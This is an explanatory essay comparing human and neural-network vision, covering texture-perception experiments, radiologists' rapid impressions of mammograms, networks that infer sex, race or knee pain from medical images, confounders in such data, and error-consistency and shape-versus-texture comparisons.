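In a large grid of this kind, about half the pixels are white, and knowing the colour of one neighbour doesn't help predict a pixel's colour. The pattern appears only in trios made up of a pixel, the one above it and the one to its left. Each trio has an even number of white pixels (none or two), whereas in random noise only about half the trios do. A program that counts even trios can detect even a diluted version of the texture. If 60% of the trios are even, the program will count about 600 in every 1,000, while in noise the count typically differs from 500 by only about 16.

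In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) measured how well people see patterns among pixels. On each trial, a viewer had 120 milliseconds to find a patch of texture in a field of black and white noise, or a patch of noise in a textured field, and then said whether it was at the top, bottom, left or right. The researchers varied the strength of the pattern to find the level at which the viewer scored halfway between chance and perfect. Four people made 47,520 judgements each. All four were most sensitive to relations between two pixels that share an edge, then to those between diagonal neighbours, then to patterns in blocks of four pixels, and least sensitive to patterns in groups of three.

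Hermundstad and colleagues place the limit in this experiment in the cortex, not the eye. The pixels were easy to see, since each was fully black or white and 14 minutes of arc across, nearly half the apparent width of the full Moon. The task also required viewers to combine information from 100 to 200 pixels, over an area that the researchers consider too wide for cells in the retina. Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020, *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*) added a middle grey, which raised the number of independent statistics for a block of four pixels from 10 to 66. They could measure thresholds precisely for second-order patterns, but in most directions beyond second order, people were too insensitive to give a reliable threshold.

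People seem to be most sensitive to the statistics that vary most across natural scenes. Hermundstad and colleagues calculated how much each statistic varied across patches of 724 photographs, and the statistics ranked in the same order by variation as by viewers' sensitivity. A statistic that is nearly the same everywhere would be of little use for telling bark from stone. Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010), in *Local statistics in natural scenes predict the saliency of synthetic textures*, had already found that people are good at seeing the statistics that are informative in natural scenes and poor at seeing the high-order ones that carry little information. It is unclear from the match whether this sensitivity comes from evolution or a lifetime of looking, which matters for how much practice could change it.

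People can see some kinds of complicated structure in images. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics* (2013) reports that viewers could tell patches of real photographs from imitations well above chance, even when the imitations came from one of the best statistical models of the time. People are sensitive to many regularities that are common in nature, but a difference between men's and women's retinas may not be one of them.

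Magnification and contrast stretching cannot help with the trios, because viewers can already see every pixel, but a filter can. For example, a program could draw a new picture with a white dot for each even trio and a black dot for each odd one. This turns a third-order difference into a first-order one, so the textured patch looks lighter than its surroundings. A patient person could do the same with a pencil. According to *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, Julesz suggested in 1981 that people perceive higher-order differences only after detailed scrutiny. Whether a program or a person does the counting, someone must first know to count trios. A block of four black or white pixels has only ten statistics to try, but a filter deep in a network may depend on thousands of pixels.

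### Adding up weak evidence

People can also miss a pattern because it is spread thinly over many pixels. Suppose that each of 50,000 pixels is, on average, 0.02 standard deviations brighter in photographs of men's eyes than in photographs of women's, where the standard deviation measures how much that pixel ordinarily varies from eye to eye. Suppose also that the pixels vary independently.

Researchers measure the strength of such evidence by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. A d′ of 0 means that the evidence is useless. For one pixel, d′ is 0.02. Adding up n pixels multiplies the shift by n but the random variation only by √n, because many of the random ups and downs cancel. For all 50,000 pixels,

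d′ = 0.02 × √50,000 = 4.47

In a two-alternative forced choice, the viewer compares two such totals, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either alone. If the evidence has a bell-shaped distribution, the proportion of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A viewer who uses a single pixel is correct 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. An ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of all 50,000 pixels, is correct 99.9% of the time.

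Efficiency compares a real viewer with the ideal one:

efficiency = (viewer's d′ / ideal d′)²

A viewer with 1% efficiency has a tenth of the ideal d′, or 0.45, and chooses correctly 62% of the time. An observer who used 500 of the 50,000 pixels perfectly would get the same score. Noise in the visual system or a poor choice of weights would have the same effect, so the viewer may still be using all the pixels.

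The ophthalmologists' score of 51.62% corresponds to a d′ of 0.06. The weaker result from the network that Delavari and colleagues trained in 2023, an AUC of 0.658, corresponds to a d′ of 0.58. Relative to that network, the ophthalmologists' efficiency was about 1%, though a score so close to guessing is also compatible with zero efficiency. The network may be far from ideal, so their true efficiency could be lower than 1%.

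The example depends heavily on the pixels being independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. If every pair of the 50,000 pixels had a correlation of 0.001, for instance because some photographs are slightly brighter overall, the best possible d′ would drop from 4.47 to 0.63 and the ideal score to 67%. So a large number of pixels does not guarantee that a network has strong evidence.

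Averaging can make the independent version visible. If each pixel varies by ten brightness levels, the shift is only a fifth of a level, which is too small for anyone to see in a single photograph. But the average of all 50,000 pixels varies by only about 0.04 levels, so a computer could display each photograph's average as a grey square, with the contrast stretched, and most people could learn to sort the squares. If the shift were upward in half the pixels and downward in the rest, a plain average would cancel it. The computer would then need the right weight for each pixel, which is the kind of thing a network learns in training.

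### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists appear to add up weak evidence of this kind without knowing it. In an interview with WBUR (2016), a researcher who studied this recalled radiologists saying, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022) describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in X-rays they saw for a fifth of a second.

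In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), radiologists saw each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for half a second and then rated it from 0 (certainly recall this patient) to 100 (certainly normal). Their d′ was about 1, which would give 76% correct in a two-way forced choice. They did no better than chance when they had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2018) reports that in an earlier study by Evans and colleagues, people without medical training could not detect the abnormal mammograms at all.

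The radiologists' failure to locate the abnormality is evidence that they did not simply glimpse it by chance. Such a glimpse is possible in half a second, and attention can reach a target before the eyes move (*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, 2019). Evans and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by showing the opposite breast, which had no visible sign of cancer. The radiologists could still distinguish these images from those of healthy women, though less well. They could also do the task when the left and right breasts came from different women, so they did not depend on a mismatch between the two sides.

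In another experiment, the researchers blurred the mammograms so that only coarse structure remained, and d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26. When they removed the coarse structure and kept the fine detail, the radiologists did not do reliably worse than with the full images. The radiologists seem to respond to a fine texture in the breast tissue. They are probably not responding to density, the share of dense tissue in the breast, because other radiologists' density ratings of the same images did not correlate with the abnormality ratings. Evans and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might still find a correlation.

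Their last experiment resembles the calculation with 50,000 pixels. They cut out image patches that each covered about an eighth of a breast. Patches without any lesion, taken from women with cancer, gave a d′ of only 0.33 to 0.40. Combining eight independent patches would give a d′ between 0.93 (0.33 × √8) and 1.13 (0.40 × √8), roughly what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts. In some comparisons the whole-breast result was lower than the patches predict, so the researchers infer that the patches are not fully independent.

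In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms for half a second each. Some were earlier mammograms from women who developed cancer later, chosen because they had no visible sign of it. The median AUC was 0.81 for mammograms with cancer, 0.65 for the opposite breast and 0.56 for the earlier mammograms, the last of which is above chance but very weak. Averaging the ratings of the two best readers raised the score for the earlier mammograms to 0.71, but the researchers picked those two by their results on the same images, so 0.71 is probably too high. The Harvard Medicine article cites a similar experiment by Wolfe and colleagues to support Lu's view that a trained radiologist would probably do as well as his networks. Scores like these show that radiologists can see something before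 a cancer is visible, but they don't come close to showing that people can match a network.

More viewing time does not seem to help much. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), radiologists' sense of abnormality was not markedly stronger with unlimited time than with half a second, and untrained viewers performed at chance in both conditions.

Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6 for agreement with their own earlier ratings, and agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. A network with fixed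 weights normally gives an image the same score each time, so a radiologist whose first impression changes from one day to the next cannot replicate its scores image by image.

Researchers may be able to find out what the radiologists respond to even though the radiologists can't explain their impressions. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) reports that measurements computed over the whole mammogram can predict how radiologists will rate it. If those measurements capture what the radiologists respond to, researchers could test for evidence replication by comparing them with the features that affect a network's score.

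### What practice can and cannot change

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in telling stimuli apart through practice. Victor and colleagues propose a model of how it could work. In the model, human vision has a fixed set of basic mechanisms, each sensitive to one statistic, and a person who knows what to look for combines them with weights suited to the task. For example, a prospector who judges how much uranium a rock contains from its speckled surface would need different weights for copper. Victor and colleagues add up the results of three studies to estimate that people have at least 15 such mechanisms for texture, not counting those for colour, orientation and scale.

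If this is right, practice can improve the weights, and better weights can greatly improve performance. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency would raise the d′ of the viewer in the pixel example from 0.45 to 1.41 and her forced-choice score from 62% to 84%. The learning need not take years. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), 20 people without medical training practiced briefly on microscope images of tissue and could then pick out abnormal tissue from half-second views at better than chance. Part of this ability was related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like.

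Practice does not sharpen the optics of the eye or add light-sensitive cells away from the fovea, but magnification makes up for both. The benefits of practice are often narrow. People who practise telling apart lines at one orientation may have to start almost from scratch at another. A more serious limit is that if none of a person's visual mechanisms responds to a statistic, no weighting of their outputs can recover it. The four viewers in the experiment by Hermundstad and colleagues were still least sensitive to trios after tens of thousands of judgements. The experiment was not a fair test of learning, however, because viewers in experiments of this type often do not know which statistic will mark the patch, as Victor and colleagues explain. Someone who practised on trios alone, with feedback, might improve. If she did not, she could still use the filter that turns even trios into white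 dots, but then the computer would be doing the part of the task that her visual system could not.

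## What do networks detect in medical images that specialists do not?

Researchers made the patterns in the texture experiments and knew what the viewers were missing, but in medical images, networks have detected patterns that nobody had described. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers reported networks that could identify a patient's sex from an image of the retina or hand, race from a chest X-ray, and pain from a knee X-ray. Specialists attempted the same task only in the study of hands, which tested just two of them.

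### Sex from the retina

The retinal result was a by-product of work on heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) wanted to estimate patients' risk from fundus photographs, and sex was one of the risk factors they tried to predict. They trained networks on about 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 people. About 95% of the photographs came from EyePACS, an American provider of screening for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank. The AUC for sex was 0.97 both on 12,026 new people from UK Biobank and on 999 new people from EyePACS.

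Most of the other predictions were weaker. The estimates of age were wrong by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the estimates of body-mass index (weight relative to height) were barely better than guessing the average. The AUC for heart attacks and similar events within five years was 0.70, while a standard European risk calculator reached 0.72 with or without the network's score added. The information a network finds in an image can therefore be unexpected and still add little to what doctors already know about the patient.

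Most of the test patients from UK Biobank were white and did not have diabetes, while most of those from EyePACS were Hispanic and diabetic, and their clinics used several types of camera. With groups this different, a quirk of one population or camera is unlikely to explain both results. But the training photographs came from the same two sources, so neither result shows how well the networks would do on photographs from elsewhere.

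Korot and colleagues trained their network on 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people in UK Biobank (their abstract gives the number of people as the number of photographs). They then tested it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the patients were older and the camera was a different model from the same maker. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for eyes without disease at the fovea, close to the original figure, but only 69.4% for eyes with such disease. This suggests that the fovea carries some of the information, although diseased eyes may differ in other ways too. The result for eyes without foveal disease is evidence that the network mainly detects something in the retina rather than something peculiar to UK Biobank's photographs.

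Like Korot and colleagues, Poplin and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge sex from the photographs. They did show three ophthalmologists heat maps of the regions that affected the predictions, without telling them which prediction each map was for. For sex, the ophthalmologists agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps came from smaller networks that the researchers trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97.

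People had already found some of the differences between men's and women's retinas. Korot and colleagues cite work at Kagoshima University Hospital in Japan, where researchers combined features such as the angles of the vessels and the path of the arteries in a simple statistical formula. A person with measuring tools could apply this formula, which reached an AUC of 0.78. Korot and colleagues take this result as a sign that features chosen by people are limited, but the comparison is unfair because the Japanese researchers had only 111 photographs.

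### Sex from the hand

In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured what specialists could do. They collected 10,318 X-rays of left hands and wrists from patients aged 5 to 70, about half aged 12 or younger. Software first cut out the hand and removed any markers beside it so the network could not use them. The researchers trained a version of VGG16 on 7,251 images and tested it on 1,531 others, where it was right 95.9% of the time.

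They then gave 50 of the X-rays to two radiologists, one with 15 years' experience and one in the third year of specialist training. The first got 58% right and the second 46%. Next, the radiologists studied other X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, together with heat maps and similar examples from the training images. The first went through 70 of these and the second 120, and neither found a consistent difference between the sexes. When they repeated the test, they scored 58% and 42%.

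Fifty images are too few to measure a weak ability. The first radiologist's score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 71%, so he or she may have had some skill, but nothing close to the network's. Yune and colleagues chose images that the network had classified correctly with complete confidence, so it scored 100% on these 50 by design, and its 95.9% comes from a different set. If the radiologists could see the evidence that the network relied on, these images should have been easy for them.

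The second radiologist was more consistent than accurate, giving the same answer on both occasions for 76% of the images. This is well above chance, so he or she was probably using a fairly stable rule that had little to do with the patient's sex.

The title *Beyond Human Perception* overstates the result for adults, at least if people are allowed to measure the bones. Yune and colleagues cite an earlier method that identifies sex in adults with 91% accuracy from eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones. They object that it is tedious and does not work for children. The network's result for children is harder to explain, because its accuracy did not vary significantly with age even though most of the sex difference in bone size develops at puberty.

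All the X-rays came from one institution, so the network may have learned something specific to that institution's images. A further test gives some support to the idea that it used anatomy. The researchers ran the network on 44 patients who had conditions affecting sexual development or were transgender. Its answer matched the recorded sex (for transgender patients, the sex assigned at birth) in 34 cases, a much lower share than in the main test. The drop would be hard to explain if the network had learned only how the hospital handled images of males and females. But the group was small and mixed, and some of the conditions may have affected the bones in unrelated ways.

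### Race from X-rays and other scans

Race is more surprising to find in an X-ray than sex, because it is largely a social category. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) defined race as a "social, political, and legal construct" and used patients' self-reported race. They trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays, totaling about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Other networks also identified Black patients from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

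The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. If the networks were really detecting body build, for example, then body build alone should be enough to predict race. They trained simple classifiers on each candidate and compared them with the networks:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diseases recorded for the patient | 0.57–0.61 |
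| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

They also considered bone density as an explanation, since it differs on average between Black and white Americans. When they cut off the brightest part of the grey scale, where bone appears, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. No single part of the image seemed essential either. In most cases, the network did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole.

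When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on a set in which each racial group had the same distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, well above chance but far below the original network's 0.97. This result fits less well with the claim that disease does not matter. However, balancing a set usually means leaving out many images, and having fewer training images may account for some of the drop.

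The researchers also filtered the images to test whether race information was present at different scales. Any image can be described as a sum of wave-like patterns, from broad shading to fine grain. A low-pass filter blurs the picture by keeping only the broad patterns, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine ones and, if strong, leaves something that looks like faint static. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring was severe. Those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Race information is therefore available at both coarse and fine scales. But the researchers trained new networks on the filtered images, so the tests do not establish which scale the original networks relied on.

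The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at four by four. An image that small is 16 grey squares, which anyone can see clearly and compare, so a person might be able to learn to detect whatever a network detects in it.

Gichoya and colleagues report no test of people's ability to identify race from scans. They write that experts "often" cannot do it, and refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that it is almost impossible. That belief may well be right, but radiologists have no reason to practise the task, and instruction might help them as it helped the ophthalmologists.

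### Pain that the standard grade misses

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) mentions another such discovery, a network that predicts how much a patient's knee hurts. Radiologists already had a way to describe these images, the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which grades knee arthritis from 0 to 4. The scale dates from the 1950s and was developed on white British patients. But the grade is a poor guide to pain. Many people with low grades have severe pain, and Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade.

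The researchers wanted to know whether this extra pain came from inside the knee or from something outside it, such as stress. They trained the network on 25,049 observations, each pairing one knee's X-ray with the patient's own pain score, and tested it on 11,320 from other patients. The score runs from 0 (worst) to 100, and Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

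The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group, so it was not simply detecting race and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients explained much less of the gap, so the useful features may be more common among Black patients. The researchers could not identify the features.

Most of what the network detected was probably familiar to radiologists. The grade and the other features they routinely record accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Anything new is in the remaining 27%. Its predictions still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

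The radiologists graded visible damage on a fixed scale, while the network was trained to predict pain, so this comparison does not measure what radiologists can see. A radiologist who looked at thousands of knee images and was told each time how much pain the patient had might also predict pain better than the grade does.

### Confounders that nobody can see

A confounder is something that correlates with the label in the data but isn't the property of interest, and training can reward a network for using it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The hospital helps predict the diagnosis if one hospital has many more cases than another.

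A radiologist may be unable to see a confounder of this kind. Suppose one hospital's machine makes every image two grey levels brighter, and most of the pneumonia patients go there. The network would outperform a radiologist who could not see the difference, just as it would if it had found a new sign of pneumonia, but the radiologist would not have overlooked anything in the lungs. A person who learned to copy the network's answers would be learning to tell which machine made the image, and the network's advantage would disappear at a hospital with a different machine.

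In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues deliberately created confounders. They used 433,469 heart ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A network trained at Stanford identified sex with an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. It was much worse at identifying race, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

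The researchers suspected that even this modest success came from features such as sex, so they varied how many men and women each racial group contained. Some arithmetic shows how such an imbalance can produce a high score. Suppose that 80% of the white patients are men and 80% of the other patients are women, and that a network detects sex perfectly but nothing else. It scores every man as more likely to be white than every woman. In a random pair of one white and one non-white patient, the white patient is a man and the other a woman 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The two are of the same sex 32% of the time, and these ties count as half:

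AUC = 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80

The network would seem to recognise race fairly well, but its AUC would be 0.5 on patients with equal numbers of men and women in each group.

Duffy and colleagues found this kind of effect. The AUC for predicting race was 0.57 when the sexes were balanced, and it rose to about 0.85 as the imbalance approached 100%, roughly the AUC for predicting sex itself. An imbalance in age had a similar effect. But changing the racial mix hardly affected the AUC for predicting sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. Hearts differ anatomically between the sexes, so a network can learn sex without relying on race. This makes it more plausible that the networks for retinas and hands also detect anatomy, although neither of those studies varied its confounders in this way.

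### How the X-ray was taken

The confounders in the heart videos cannot explain the results for chest X-rays. In the tests by Gichoya and colleagues, age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of only 0.65, while the networks scored well over 0.9. A more plausible explanation is the way the images were made, including the exposure, the patient's position and the processing software. They also found that networks still worked when all the images came from one machine or one hospital. This makes differences between machines a less likely explanation, but staff can use different settings for different patients on the same machine.

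Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a network needs to see anatomy to identify race. They took nearly 300,000 images from 2021 and kept only the number of pixels at each level of grey, which removes every shape. The network could still identify race from these counts. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness did not predict race (AUC 0.5), but the two results are compatible because images with the same average can have completely different counts, as when one is half black and half white and the other is grey all over. Grey levels depend both on the body and on how staff took and processed the image, so we cannot tell from the counts alone which of these the network is detecting.

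More direct evidence comes from Lotter (2024), who found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* that the settings influence how networks recognise race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy, and the bias is that this happens more often to some groups than to others. Lotter's findings are good evidence that the networks respond to something other than anatomy. But the settings may not fully explain the networks' predictions, and staff may choose settings to suit the patient's body, in which case the settings carry some information about anatomy.

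*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. Its developers trained a small vision transformer to recognise race from 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among white, Asian and Black patients. They then took the white and Asian patients' images for which the network was more than 95% confident, and looked for differences between the two sets. They conclude that success at predicting race is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". The evidence makes this plausible but does not establish it, because two sets of images can differ in many ways that had no effect on the network. To show that a cue drives the predictions, researchers would have to add or remove it and see whether the network's scores change.

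### Information that a network contains but may not use

Networks can also pick up information about race without being trained to predict it. Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting network predicted race well even when race and disease were only weakly related in the data, and the researchers concluded that such networks might use race in their diagnoses.

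Glocker and colleagues object that the test shows only that the information is present in the network. Suppose the second-to-last layer produces two numbers, x and y. An object is blue if x + y is positive and orange otherwise, and it is a circle if x − y is positive and a cross otherwise. A last layer trained on colour will add the two numbers. Replacing it with a layer that subtracts them would predict shape perfectly, although shape never affected the network's answers about colour. In the same way, a disease network could contain everything needed to predict race without its diagnoses depending on race. If the replacement layer fails to predict race, the original network probably did not use that information, but success does not show that it did.

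A specialist might learn to recognise every feature that a researcher can extract from a network and still miss the evidence the network relies on.

There is some evidence that networks use demographic information when they diagnose patients. MIT News (2024) reports that the networks best at predicting patients' demographics also had the biggest "fairness gaps", or differences in how well they diagnosed different groups. The researchers suggest that these networks take demographic shortcuts, but the correlation could have other causes.

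The mix of patients in the test images is one possible reason that networks miss disease more often in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues measured how often a network wrongly labelled patients as having no disease, with the threshold set so that the overall rate was 20%. The rate for Black patients was 23% in one large collection of images and 25% in another. The researchers then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and in how common each disease was. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, without any change to the networks.

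## Do people and networks make the same errors and use the same evidence?

A person and a network can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images, so equal accuracy does not show that they process images alike. Researchers therefore compare the two sets of answers image by image. They also alter the images to see what the answers depend on.

### Counting shared errors

Two observers who are usually right will often be right together by luck. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a measure called error consistency, which discounts the agreement that the observers' accuracies alone would produce. If the observers are right on shares p1 and p2 of the images, and their errors are unrelated, then

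expected agreement = p1 p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The first term is the share of images that both get right, and the second is the share that both get wrong. Error consistency, or kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the two are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

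Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images and agree on 80, meaning both are right or both are wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The observers share ten of their 20 errors, whereas unrelated errors would coincide on about four images. If they shared no errors, they would agree on only 60 images and kappa would be −0.25.

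Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two observers of equal accuracy. If one observer copied some answers from the other and gave the rest independently, kappa would be the share they had to copy to produce the observed agreement. In the example, copying 37.5% of the answers gives an agreement of 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.80.

Kappa counts two observers as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language* (2026), which classifies the mistakes of models that describe pictures, describes a Gemini model mistaking a lamp for a gun. A person who mistook the same lamp for a vase would count as agreeing with the model. The retinal task has only two possible answers, so two observers who are both wrong must have given the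 same answer. A kappa of 1 would therefore amount to output replication on the images tested in that task, but not in a task with sixteen possible answers.

### Errors on altered pictures

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks with people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of sixteen labels, such as cat, chair or truck. The kappas below are for 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another:

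| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

AlexNet dates from 2012, and ResNet-50 is a later, more accurate network with fifty layers. CORnet-S is modeled on the primate visual system and has feedback connections, as the brain does. Its errors still resembled ResNet-50's far more than any person's, so feedback alone does not make a network err like a person. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not make more humanlike errors on these pictures, although they did on silhouettes.

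*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. By then the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shapes and surfaces), more accurate networks had higher error consistency with people. This was not true of the other twelve, which included pictures with noise or false colours. Networks trained on very large collections came closest to people, particularly CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

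The networks mostly made the same errors as one another, whatever their design. The researchers suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. They report that networks of one design trained on very different pictures agreed less with one another than networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. If they are right, some of the difference between people and networks comes from what each has seen rather than how each works.

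Later work has made these comparisons less certain. If two observers differ in accuracy, kappa cannot reach 1. Suppose a person is right on 90% of the images and a network on 60%. They can agree on at most 70%, when the person is right on every image that the network gets right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so kappa cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29. Klein and colleagues point out that the people in the 2021 experiment were closer in accuracy to one another than to the networks, so kappa was likely to be higher between people for that reason alone.

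Kappa also varies a lot by chance. Even with 400 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that the 2021 experiment found between people and networks. After reanalysing the full data, Klein and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is "probably real". But many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant, so rankings of which network errs most like a person are unreliable.

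*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with answers decoded from the brain activity of monkeys. The average kappa was 0.13 between a network and a monkey, and 0.22 between monkeys. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table. The paper attributes the low kappas between people and networks at least partly to unequal accuracy.

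### Shape and texture

A low kappa shows that two observers differ, but not what each is responding to. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had made the pictures with conflicting shapes and surfaces to find this out (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). The pictures serve the same purpose as the red square in the card-sorting example.

Researchers used software to repaint photographs of objects with the textures of other objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's first choice for that picture was "Indian elephant". The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG16's. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured what people preferred to name, not what they could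 see.

ResNet-50's preference for texture came from its training. The researchers took ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, and repainted each one in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures matched the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. Small patches of texture are therefore enough for much of the ordinary task, so training on it does little to make a network learn shapes.

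Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the test is badly flawed. It reports a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. It also considers only a few of the labels that a network can give. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of them, the average network identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither.

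People struggle with these pictures too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either shapes or textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. A person trying to sort the pictures by texture, as ResNet-50 appears to, would often not recognize the texture. Agreement on textures rose to 0.80 with cleaner pictures that the researchers made, so people can use texture as evidence if it is clear enough.

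The new pictures show only a shape or only a texture. A network scores 1 on a picture if the correct label is its first choice, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Its texture preference is its average score on textures divided by the sum of its average scores on textures and shapes. ResNet-50's was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The two results are compatible, since a network can recognise shapes and textures equally well on their own and still choose the label that matches the texture when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also selected objects with an especially distinctive shape or texture, and these objects may not be typical.

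Part of the old score comes from the background, which the software repaints along with the object. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks as much as training on repainted pictures did, so that training may have taught networks to ignore backgrounds more than to recognise shapes.

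Newer networks vary in how much they rely on shape. In 2023, researchers at Google reported a shape score of 87% on the old test for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Kim and colleagues found that two families of large networks, OpenCLIP (which learns from captions, as CLIP does) and DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), preferred shape on the clean pictures. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. It uses repainted pictures, so some of the objections to the old test may apply. A network's preference for texture seems to depend on what it learned from, and people can use texture even though they prefer shape.

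### Blurred mammograms

A network's behaviour on everyday photographs is a poor guide to what it relies on in an X-ray. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested what radiologists and networks rely on in mammograms by removing fine detail and measuring how their answers changed. An observer that does worse without some piece of information was probably using it.

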